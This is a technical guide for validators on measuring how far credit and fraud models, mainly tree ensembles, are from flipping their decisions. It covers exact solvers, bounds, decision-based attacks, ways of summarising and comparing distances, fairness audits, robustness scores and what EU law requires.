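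This result describes the worst case, and some real problems are much easier. If an applicant can change only three fields, and the ensemble has 200 different split points on each, the splits divide the space into 201³, or about 8 million, boxes. The validator can score the nearest usable point in each box and keep the nearest one that changes the decision. This gives the exact distance because the score is constant within each box, whereas a grid search on a neural network also needs a bound on how much the score varies between grid points.

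### An exact search with a mixed-integer solver

When more fields can change, the standard exact method is Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program. It has a variable p for each split point, equal to 1 if the changed record is below the split and 0 otherwise, and a variable l for each leaf, equal to 1 if the record lands there. Four groups of constraints make these variables behave like the ensemble:

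- For split points on the same feature in increasing order, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K. A value below 30,000 is also below 40,000.
- The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
- At each split, the leaf variables on the "below" side add up to at most p, and those on the other side to at most 1 − p.
- The sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by its l, is on the other side of the decision threshold.

The solver minimises the distance, which is also a weighted sum of the p variables. Suppose a feature is at 0.4 and has split points at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. In L1, its contribution is

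0.1 · p(0.3) + 0.1 · (1 − p(0.5)) + 0.3 · (1 − p(0.8))

A value between 0.3 and 0.5 adds nothing to the distance, a value from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.1, and a value of 0.8 or more adds 0.4. For L2, the solver minimises the sum of squared changes in the same way. For L-infinity, it minimises one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change in every feature.

Limits on which changes are permitted become further constraints. Fixing a field's p variables makes the field immutable, and a one-hot field needs a constraint that exactly one of its columns is above 0.5. Although the formula for a loan instalment is not linear, the instalment is a constant multiple of the amount when the rate and term are fixed. A validator can therefore add variables for the instalment and the amount, and solve the problem once for each available term.

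If the solver reports that no solution exists, no permitted change flips the decision. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses this search as its strongest attack for that reason. If the solver returns a record, the validator should score it on the real model, because Kantchelian and colleagues' constraint allows a score exactly at the threshold, which their own decision rule can assign to the original class.

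They tested the method on images of handwritten 2s and 6s. Boosted trees and random forests had smaller distances than every other type of model in all four norms. The tree distances were exact, while those for a neural network and one support vector machine came from attacks and so may be too large. But the solver also gave exact distances for linear models and a shallow network, and those were larger than the trees' distances too.

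Kantchelian and colleagues then trained 1,000 boosted trees on records altered in a few pixels. The model was harder to flip in L0 but easier to flip in L1, L2 and L-infinity. Its distances were also much harder to compute: the solver was still running after a day, so they reported the closest flip it found within an hour, which gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance.

### Lower and upper bounds from overlapping leaves

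Chen and colleagues give up exactness for speed and prove a lower bound on the distance. They discard every leaf that the record cannot reach within the budget, then link any two leaves from different trees whose boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group shares a common region. A changed record therefore corresponds to a *clique*, a set of leaves that are all linked to one another, with one leaf from each tree.

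Listing every clique takes too long for a large ensemble, so the method merges the trees in small groups. In the example with three voting trees, suppose an acceptance counts as +1 and a rejection as −1, and the feature can change by up to 2, so that it lies between 9 and 13. If the trees are treated separately, their worst votes are −1, −1 and +1, which add up to −1, so a flip seems possible. Merging trees 1 and 2 shows that they never both reject, so their worst combined vote is 0. Adding tree 3 gives +1, which proves that no flip exists within 2.

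Larger groups give tighter bounds but take longer, and merging all the trees gives the exact answer. A binary search over the budget then finds the largest distance the method can prove safe.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) finds an upper bound by searching among the leaves directly. The attack starts from 20 random points where the decision flips, moves each closer to the original record by bisection, and notes which leaf of each tree it lands in. It then replaces one leaf at a time, choosing a new combination of leaves whose regions overlap, that still flips the decision and lies closer to the original record. It stops when no single replacement helps. Changing a leaf can move several features at once and cross a region where the decision has not flipped, which would block a search that follows the boundary in small steps.

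The table shows results for boosted trees on tabular data, though none of these papers timed its method on credit or fraud data. Distances are L-infinity, measured on features scaled to between 0 and 1, and times are per record. The exact times and the clique results come from Chen and colleagues. The leaf attack results come from Zhang and colleagues, who used the same models.

| Data | Exact search | Clique bound ÷ exact distance | Time | Leaf attack ÷ exact distance | Time |
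|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.06 s | 0.86 | 0.02 s | 1.05 | 0.002 s |
| Web spam | 47 s | 0.66 | 0.4 s | 1.25 | 0.05 s |
| Forest cover | 355 s | 0.79 | 3.4 s | 1.14 | 0.04 s |
| HIGGS (physics) | 68 min | 0.79 | 1.3 s | 1.00 | 0.04 s |

On the forest data, the two fast methods together place the average distance between 0.022 and 0.032 and take under four seconds per record. The exact average is 0.028, but the solver took about six minutes per record.

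The ratios are approximate, partly because the exact averages for forest cover and HIGGS cover only 50 records, compared with 500 for the fast methods. Zhang and colleagues also seem to have calculated the ratios from rounded averages. Their figure for the leaf attack on web spam is 0.001, so the unrounded average could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015. The leaf attack did worse on images of digits and clothing, where it overstated the distance by a factor of about two. On random forests, its average L2 distance was within 7% of the exact average on eight datasets.

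### Reusing earlier searches

A validator usually needs distances for thousands of records from the same model. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that the flips for one model tend to change the same few features. Their method finds these features from the first few hundred records, then freezes all the others and deletes every branch that the record can no longer reach.

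A flip on the smaller ensemble is also a flip on the full one, because the deleted branches don't affect its score. If the restricted search finds no flip, there may still be one that requires changing a frozen feature. The restricted search missed an average of 6.4% of the flips that the full search found, and 11.8% in the worst case. A mixed version runs the full search whenever the restricted one fails, so it misses none of these flips.

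Cascioli and colleagues ran the exact solver on 10,000 records from each of ten datasets, with a limit of one minute per record. For XGBoost models, each run took between 7.7 minutes and 3.7 hours, and the mixed version was 1.6 to 5.5 times as fast. Random forests were harder, and six of the ten runs reached the overall limit of six hours. The fastest XGBoost run, on the forest data, took about 0.05 seconds per record. Chen and colleagues needed 355 seconds per record on a dataset of the same name with a different model, so a published time is a poor guide to how long another ensemble will take.

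Veritas, an approximate search for the most extreme score within a fixed budget, took between 6 seconds and 12 minutes for 10,000 records on the XGBoost models.

The mixed version preserves robust accuracy at a given budget but not the minimal distance, because the distance to a flip found by the restricted search is only an upper bound on the minimum. That flip can still be a good starting point for the exact solver.

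### Ensembles designed to be easy to verify

Calzavara and colleagues avoid the hard problem by restricting the model to what they call a *large-spread* ensemble, in which any two split points on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is a budget fixed before training. A change of at most k to a feature can then cross its split points in only one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features and can be combined.

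The verifier finds the smallest attack on each tree and combines just enough of them to change the majority vote. Suppose five trees vote, the budget k is 0.015, and the three smallest attacks have sizes 0.003, 0.004 and 0.012. In L-infinity, the combined size is the largest of these, 0.012. In L2, it is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.013. Both are within the budget, so a flip exists. In L1, the sizes add up to 0.019, so no flip exists within the budget.

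Calzavara and colleagues' verifier took 129 seconds to check a large-spread ensemble of 101 trees on the whole test set of images of 2s and 6s. SILVA, an existing verifier, took 22,220 seconds on an ordinary random forest of the same size and left 168 images undecided under a limit of two minutes per image.

The restriction lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points in most of their tests, but sometimes by much more. On malware data, the accuracy of the 101-tree models fell from 98% to 88% or 89%. On web spam, it fell from 94% to 85% at the largest budget, which was only 0.0006 of each feature's range.

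The method is also poorly suited to measuring average distances, because it is exact only up to k. If a record has no flip within 0.0006, the verifier shows only that its distance is larger. A validator can't apply the method to an existing XGBoost model, since it needs a majority vote and specially trained trees. It suits a lender that can choose its model and wants guaranteed robust accuracy at one small budget.

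### Attacks that see only the decision

Sometimes the validator can submit records to a model but cannot inspect its trees, perhaps because a vendor owns it. Decision-based attacks such as HopSkipJump need only the model's accept-or-reject decisions, not its gradients. They start from a record that gets the opposite decision and move along the boundary towards the original record, sampling nearby points to choose a direction. On tree ensembles, they get stuck at the boundary's many corners.

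In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, HopSkipJump's average L-infinity distance was 1.4 times the exact one on the diabetes data, 2.6 times on forest cover and about 29 times on web spam. Each flip gave a valid upper bound, but using HopSkipJump's figures to compare the web spam model with a neural network would have made the trees look far more robust than they were. The XGBoost results in *FraudBench* also come from an attack that uses only model outputs, so the true robustness of those models may be lower.

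In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) designed a decision-based attack for tables. It makes random changes of increasing size until the decision flips, favouring features with high SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the model's output. It bisects between the last unflipped record and the first flipped one, then moves features back towards their original values one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped. Categorical fields switch between whole categories, and every change must stay within the permitted ranges.

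On a credit-card approval dataset, the attack succeeded on 95.8% of records for XGBoost, 96.1% for CatBoost (another boosted ensemble), 95.9% for a random forest and 95.7% for a decision tree. Kazoom and colleagues also list an earlier black-box attack by other researchers that succeeded on 32% for a decision tree, but that tree was a different model.

These success rates do not measure distance, and the paper does not compare the attack with an exact solver. On the credit data, the attack averaged 10 iterations, the maximum, for all three ensembles, so a longer search might have found closer points where the prediction flips.

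The attack weights each feature by its SHAP value when measuring distance, so it shares a problem with Cartella and colleagues' norm for fraud checks in that the weights depend on the model. A validator can still use the flips by remeasuring their distances in the report's norm and units.

### Gradients from a substitute network

Another option is to train a neural network to imitate the trees and run a gradient-based attack on the network, but a smooth network tends to miss small regions. Suppose an ensemble accepts applications when a feature is between 0.50 and 0.52 or above 0.90, and the record is at 0.40. The network may miss the narrow band and put its boundary near 0.90. The attack then returns a change of about 0.50, five times the true minimum of 0.10. Bisecting between the record and the attack's result doesn't correct this, because all the midpoints lie above the band.

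The network may also place its boundary too close, so the validator still has to score every flip on the trees.

A validator who has the model file has little reason to use a substitute, since the leaf attack is fast and works on the real trees. Without the file, a substitute is worth running alongside a decision-based attack, because the two methods fail for different reasons.

### When a very small distance matters

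Exact distances for trees can be tiny, averaging 0.00076 of a feature's range on the web spam data. Tree learners place split points between neighbouring training values, which are close together when a feature has many distinct values. Many records therefore lie close to a split, though crossing it flips the decision only if the score changes enough.

The effect is strongest in L-infinity, where every feature can change by the full distance at once. Suppose an application is 1.2 above the threshold in logits, and each of its 30 features is within 0.01 of a split that lowers the logit by 0.05. Crossing all 30 splits lowers the logit by 1.5, which flips the decision at an L-infinity distance of at most 0.01. The L1 distance is at most 0.30, and the applicant would have to alter 30 fields. Reporting L1 or L0 alongside L-infinity shows whether a small L-infinity distance depends on many coordinated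 changes.

Rounding on the form can also rule out such small changes. If income has a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, a distance of 0.0005 is a change of 10 euros. An applicant can make that change if the form asks for income to the nearest euro, but not if it offers bands of 5,000 euros.

At this scale, the solver's settings can affect the result. Kantchelian and colleagues add a margin of 0.0001 to make sure a change crosses its split. That would be 13% of the average distance on web spam, or 2 euros on a standardised income feature.

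The width of the flipped region is also useful because the minimal distance doesn't capture it. It is easy to calculate for trees, since the region is the overlap of the leaf boxes. For an applicant with an income of 40,000 euros, the minimal distance is the same whether the model accepts everything above 40,010 or accepts incomes from 40,010 to 40,030 but rejects those just above and below. Anyone who rounds up will get through in the first case, but in the second an applicant would need to know the model well or be lucky to benefit.

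Tiny distances matter even when nobody manipulates the input, if the field changes from day to day. For example, a 10-euro overnight change in a card balance should not change whether a loan is approved.

### When to pay for an exact answer

For a single tree, or an ensemble with only two or three mutable fields, the exact distance takes so little compute that there is no reason to estimate it. For a larger ensemble, the validator can run the leaf attack and the clique bound on every record, then run the exact solver on the records where the exact distance could change a conclusion.

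Comparing two models is one such case. If the bounds put one model's average distance between 0.8 and 1.1 and the other's between 1.0 and 1.3, either model could be more robust. Solving more records exactly narrows both intervals. If the intervals were 0.3 to 0.5 and 1.0 to 1.3, exact answers would not change the ranking.

The solver can also be used to estimate how much the attack overstates distances on the lender's own model. Solving 50 randomly chosen records takes about five hours at six minutes each. If the attack's average distance on those records is 10% above the exact average, its distances for the remaining records are probably too large by a similar amount, though this is an estimate, not a bound. As with neural networks, records on which the solver runs out of time should stay in the sample with the bounds it reached.

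## Turn the distances into a score and compare models

After the search, a validator has a confirmed flip for most records and, for some, also a proven lower bound on the distance. The usual summary of these distances is an average, which can hide the records that are easiest to flip.

### What an average hides

Suppose every record is 0.5 from the boundary under model A. Under model B, half the records are at 0.1 and half at 0.9. Both models have an average distance of 0.5.

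| Budget | Decisions flipped, model A | Decisions flipped, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A lender worried about small misstatements should prefer A, and one worried about larger ones should prefer B. The median doesn't distinguish the models either. With an even number of records, it is usually the midpoint of the middle two distances, which is 0.5 for both models. The 10th percentile does differ, at 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B.

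A few very distant records can also dominate an average. If 99 records are 0.1 from the boundary and one is 40 away, the average is about 0.5, although a change of just over 0.1 flips nearly every decision.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, recommend looking at the whole distribution of distances. The simplest way is to plot a curve showing, for each size of change, the share of records whose distance to the boundary is smaller. The team used an exact verifier to compute distances for 12 networks that recognise handwritten digits. At an L-infinity budget of 0.012, one network had a robust accuracy of 100% and another had 93%. At 0.04, the first had 49% and the second had 66%, so the ranking had reversed.

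For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long upper tail that pulls the average up. If the median is 0.5 and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the average is 0.82, but 5% of records are within 0.10 of the boundary. The pattern may not hold for credit models. The evidence for it comes from about a hundred images per network and data split, and most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained to resist attacks did not fit it.

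### A low percentile, with its uncertainty

If a report has room for only one number besides the average, a low percentile is a good choice. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues suggest the 5th percentile, which is the size of change that 95% of records withstand. A risk committee might want to know this figure, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a perturbation budget in advance.

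A confidence interval for the 5th percentile can be read from the sorted distances. In a random sample of 200 records, an average of 10 lie below the true 5th percentile, and by the binomial distribution the number is between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from the 5th smallest distance to the 17th smallest. This method can't produce a 95% interval from 20 records, because in 36% of such samples even the smallest distance is above the true 5th percentile.

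Kielhöfer and colleagues tested the method on three of the digit networks. It needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably. A version that assumes a log-normal distribution needed about 100. With too few images, the intervals usually overlapped and rarely favoured the wrong network. A tabular model may need more records, especially if its distances don't fit the assumed distribution.

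When the distances come from attacks, the confidence interval describes the percentile of the *reported* distances, and the percentile of the minimal distances may be lower.

### Separate results for classes and groups

An average over everyone can also hide differences between groups. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) found that the distances differed significantly between digits within the same network, and that balanced accuracy across classes does not guarantee balanced robustness. For a lender, the relevant groups might be age bands, first-time borrowers or applicants from one sales channel.

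Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, use boundary distances to look for unfair treatment. They copy every record and change only the protected field, such as gender. This change alone may flip some decisions. For the rest, they compare the average distance before and after the change, and the two averages should be nearly equal.

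The auditor should run this comparison separately for rejected and accepted applicants. A longer distance is worse for a rejected applicant, who has to change more to get a loan, but better for an accepted one. If a model puts women 0.2 farther from the boundary than men among rejected applicants and 0.2 nearer among accepted ones, women are worse off in both cases. If each sex has equal numbers of rejected and accepted applicants, these differences cancel out in the overall average.

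Distance to the boundary can reveal an effect that barely shows in the predicted probability. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network to predict high incomes from census data and examined its prediction for a 25-year-old Black man. The network put his probability of having a low income at 0.9989, and changing his race moved that figure by at most 0.0007. They then held his education fixed and searched for the smallest change to his data that would flip the prediction. That change raised his age to 41.9, but only to 32.4 when his race was changed to Asian. Saturation partly explains why the probability moved so little, since a drop of 0.0007 from 0.9989 lowers the logit by about 0.5.

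They also audited two credit models. One network predicted with 81.8% accuracy whether 30,000 credit-card customers would miss their next payment. For one customer with a bill of $3,913, the prediction changed to "no default" only if the bill fell to minus $2,310,000, with everything else unchanged. A customer who owes nothing cannot default, so a bill of zero should have been enough to change the prediction. The training data contained no such cases, and the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

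The other network rated applicants in data from FICO, a credit-scoring company, as good or bad risks. For one applicant rated bad, changing any single field could not flip the rating, and changing two fields could flip it for only 29 of the 190 pairs. The nearest flip changed five fields. One change moved the applicant's latest missed payment from two months ago to the current month, which ought to make the rating worse. A validator who reads a few dozen of the nearest flips may find errors like this that a summary of the flips' sizes would not show.

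Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also biased the credit-card model on purpose by removing 70% of the customers under 35 from its training data. Age became the third most influential field in flipping its decisions. They then added flips that changed age, with the original labels, to the training data and retrained the network. Age fell to eleventh place, and accuracy rose from 80.83% to 80.9%.

The searches that produce these distances don't prove that they found the closest flip. A search can work less well for one group than for another, which can create a gap that the model doesn't have. Before reporting a gap between groups, the validator should repeat the checks for missed flips within each group.

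### What to do when the search finds no flip

Suppose a search with a distance limit of 2.0 finds flips for four records, at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4. It finds no flip for a fifth record, whose true distance is 3.5.

| Treatment of the failure | Average |
|---|---|
| Leave the record out | 0.60 |
| Count it as zero | 0.48 |
| Count it as 2.0, the search limit | 0.88 |
| Use the true distance | 1.18 |

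Leaving the record out roughly halves the average. It can also make an improved model look worse. If a new version of the model moves the boundary too far from the record at 1.4 for the search to reach, the average over the remaining three records falls from 0.60 to 0.33.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, 2016) proposes a statistic with the same weakness, *adversarial severity*, which averages only the distances below a chosen budget. The paper pairs it with *adversarial frequency*, the share of records whose distance is below the budget. Reporting both is safer than reporting the average alone. In the example, the share of records with a flip drops from 80% to 60% in the new version, which explains why the average fell.

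The median is less affected by failed searches. The validator ranks the failed record above all the others, so the median of the five distances is 0.5. This is an upper bound on the true median whatever the failed record's true distance is, and it stays finite as long as the search succeeds on more than half the records. The same method works for the 5th or 10th percentile, even if many searches fail.

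To report an average, the validator can cap every distance at the search limit of 2.0. The result, 0.88, is an upper bound on the average of the capped minimal distances, since no capped distance can exceed 2.0. For a fair comparison, the validator must use the same cap for both models. The validator must also label the number a capped average, because the ordinary average may be higher.

A failed search does not prove a lower bound on the distance. The fifth record could be 0.1 from the boundary, with a zero gradient that stopped the search at its first step. Its result is therefore "no flip found up to 2.0" rather than "distance above 2.0". Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with incomplete waiting times, has standard tools for values known only to exceed a limit. These tools suit only records with a verifier's proof, because they would treat the failed record as proven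 safe up to 2.0.

Bosman and colleagues had such proofs. When their verifier timed out between a size it had proved safe and a size with a known flip, they recorded the smaller size. This happened for 61 of 2,301 combinations of image and network, so it hardly affected the curves.

Sometimes a solver proves that no permitted change flips the decision for a record. That record's distance is then infinite, which makes the average infinite too. The report should give the share of such records and summarize the distances for the whole group with percentiles.

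### Compare two models on the same records

A fair comparison uses the same records, norm, scale and permitted changes for both models. If the validator excludes records that a model misclassifies, the two models may have different records, so the comparison should use only those that both classify correctly. It should also use the same attacks, with the same number of steps, on both models. Scoring each model's flips on the other model takes very little compute and sometimes finds a nearer flip.

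The next step is to subtract the distances record by record. Here are five applications under two models:

| Application | Model C | Model D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.14 |

The distances vary far more between applications than between models. If the analyst treats the columns as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference in means is 0.46, so a difference of 0.14 looks like noise. If the analyst instead subtracts one model's distance from the other's for each application, the standard error of the mean difference is only 0.024.

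Across the 12 digit networks, the rank correlation between two networks' distances on the same test images averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. If two models' distances have equal variance and a Pearson correlation of 0.39, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 39%, so an unpaired comparison would need about 1.6 times as many records for the same precision.

#### Bootstrap intervals

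The bootstrap estimates how much the difference depends on which records happened to be in the sample. For a sample of 500 records, it works as follows:

1. Draw 500 records at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, and keep each record's two distances together.
2. Calculate the average difference, or the difference in medians or in 5th percentiles.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the results.
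4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

If the range includes zero, the sample isn't enough to tell which model has the larger reported distance. When several records belong to the same customer or card, the validator should draw whole customers or cards rather than individual records, because ten payments on one card carry less information than ten payments on different cards.

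The bootstrap does not measure the error of the search. Resampling the inflated distances from Scholten's direct attack on TabPFN would have given an interval around an inflated estimate, and adding records would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

#### Brackets

Because the search has error, comparing models requires a lower and an upper bound on each model's average distance. Suppose model A's average lies in [0.30, 0.90] and model B's in [0.35, 0.50]. The models cannot be ranked, even though A's midpoint is higher (0.60 against 0.425), because the difference, A minus B, could be anywhere from 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 to 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55.

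Narrowing A's interval could show which model ranks higher. A would rank higher if a better verifier raised the lower end of its interval to 0.55, and B would rank higher if a better attack lowered the upper end of A's interval to 0.33. Narrowing only B's interval can't determine the ranking, because that interval lies entirely inside A's.

The same reasoning applies at each budget. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that flips bound robust accuracy from above and proofs bound it from below. A validator can therefore draw an upper and a lower curve for each model. Model A is more robust than model B at a given budget if A's lower curve is above B's upper curve.

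To account for sampling error as well, the validator can bootstrap A's lower bounds minus B's upper bounds. If the whole bootstrap interval is above zero, the result is strong evidence that A has the larger average distance. Many comparisons will have no useful lower bounds, so their conclusions have to be narrower, for example that the same attacks needed changes 0.14 larger on average to flip model D's predictions.

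### Report predictive quality alongside

A constant model that accepts everyone has an infinite distance, which no real model can beat, but it is useless.

Accuracy may not reveal the problem. In the Lending Club data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, borrowers repaid about 80% of the loans, so a constant model that accepts everyone would be about 80% accurate. Their trained models were 82% to 83% accurate. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) shows the difference more clearly. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. It was about 0.90 for the trained models and would be 0.5 for the constant model.

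Most cases are less extreme. For example, a model may gain distance but lose some accuracy by relying less on the fields that applicants can change. The report should therefore give the AUC, the share of bad loans or frauds the model catches at the threshold used in practice, and the share of good customers it turns away. If one model is better on both prediction and distance, the choice is easy. Otherwise the lender has to decide how much predictive quality to give up for the extra distance.

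Robustness can also differ greatly between models of similar accuracy. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) compares two image networks whose accuracy differed by 1.25%. The first had an average robustness of 11.77 and a maximum of 27, while the second had an average of 3.62 and a maximum of 13. These averages cover all 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, nearly all of which look like random noise, so they may be a poor guide to robustness on real images. For the same reason, a lender should average over real applications.

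### A single score for a CatBoost model

Some tools condense everything into one number. Silva and colleagues built such a score into AURORA and tried it on a CatBoost model. The data were network records for detecting intrusions, with two numerical and two categorical fields, so the results show how the score behaves but nothing about credit or fraud. The score is

100 − (S + M + D) / 3

S is the success rate of attacks that aim for one particular class, here "no intrusion". M is the share of predictions that change, and D is the percentage loss of accuracy. AURORA multiplies S and M by a discount for implausible changes. If T is the plausibility limit and x is the amount by which the distance exceeds it, the multiplier is

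- 1 if x is zero
- 1 − 0.9x/T if x is at most T
- T / (20(x − T/2)) if x is larger

With a limit of 4, a change of size 6 keeps 55% of its weight and a change of size 8 keeps 10%. The published results match those obtained by applying one discount to each attack, based on that attack's median distance.

Silva and colleagues ran two sets of attacks on 1,000 records. The first set was A2PM, an attack for tabular data, and three general attacks whose results they repaired into valid records. The second was the same three general attacks in their original form. The table shows the untargeted attacks, in which any change of class counts as success.

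| Attack | Predictions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| ZOO, repaired | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump, original | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| ZOO, original | 0% | 0% |

The original HopSkipJump attack put values as high as 247,739 into one-hot columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Its median distance was 147, compared with a limit of about 4, so the discount removed nearly all of its effect.

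AURORA calculates the score twice, once from the averages over all attacks and once from the strongest attack for each term.

| Attacks | S | M | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to tables, average | 36.3 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 65 |
| Suited to tables, strongest | 84.5 | 89.2 | 88.6 | 13 |
| Original, average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 49.4 | 83 |
| Original, strongest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 81.1 | 73 |

The same model received scores of 13 and 83, which AURORA labels "not robust" and "very robust". Silva and colleagues present the higher scores as a warning about unsuitable attacks. The formula exaggerates the contrast because it discounts S and M but not D. When the discount reduces S and M to almost nothing, the score cannot fall below about 67, which AURORA labels "robust", even if the attack changes every prediction.

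Another flaw in the average of 65 is that it includes ZOO, one of the four attacks suited to tables, which estimates slopes from nearby scores and changed no predictions. Without ZOO, the average would be about 54, and the label would drop from "robust" to "moderately robust". Anyone could raise a model's average score by adding attacks that don't work. The worst case avoids this problem, though using each record's nearest flip across all attacks would be stricter.

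The score also doesn't measure distance within the plausibility limit. A model whose predictions flip at 0.1 gets the same score as one whose predictions flip at 3.9. The score is closer to robust accuracy at one large perturbation budget, so it can't replace a distribution of distances.

### Training against one attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues trained three kinds of model on Lending Club data and altered only fields that applicants might manipulate, such as income and loan purpose. They trained each protected model on 80% unaltered and 20% altered records. They found that robustness to gradient-based attacks carried over only weakly to random corruption. *Salt-and-pepper noise* moves some fields to their minimum or maximum without using gradients. The table gives the transformer's AUC, with one row for each kind of training and one column for each kind of test data.

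| Training | Unaltered | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered records only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| All attacks mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on the fast gradient sign method raised the AUC against that attack by 0.112 but did not help against salt-and-pepper noise, and training on the noise did not help against the gradient attack. Mixed training gave the most balanced results. The same pattern appeared in loans from Prosper, another lending platform. A validator should therefore test a model with attacks that its developers did not use in training.

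The figure of 0.980 is higher than the 0.901 on unaltered records. The attack altered only loans that ended in default, to make them look safe, but the transformer caught 94% of them after the attack, up from 68% before. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise.

After adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, logistic regression caught 71% of unaltered defaults and 87% of altered ones. An attack that used this model's own weights could only have made each default look safer, so the share caught could not have risen. Unless the code has an error, the attack must have used another model's weights, probably those of the model trained on unaltered data. A high AUC on such records doesn't show that the nearest flip has moved farther away, so a validator has to check by running a new search on each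 retrained model.

### What EU law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to be as resilient as possible to errors and to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the safeguards must cover inputs designed to make a model err. The Act's entry for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

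Article 15 specifies no norm, budget or minimum distance, so a lender should check whether a technical standard now prescribes any of these. An average distance can support the lender's case, but the Act sets no passing value for it.
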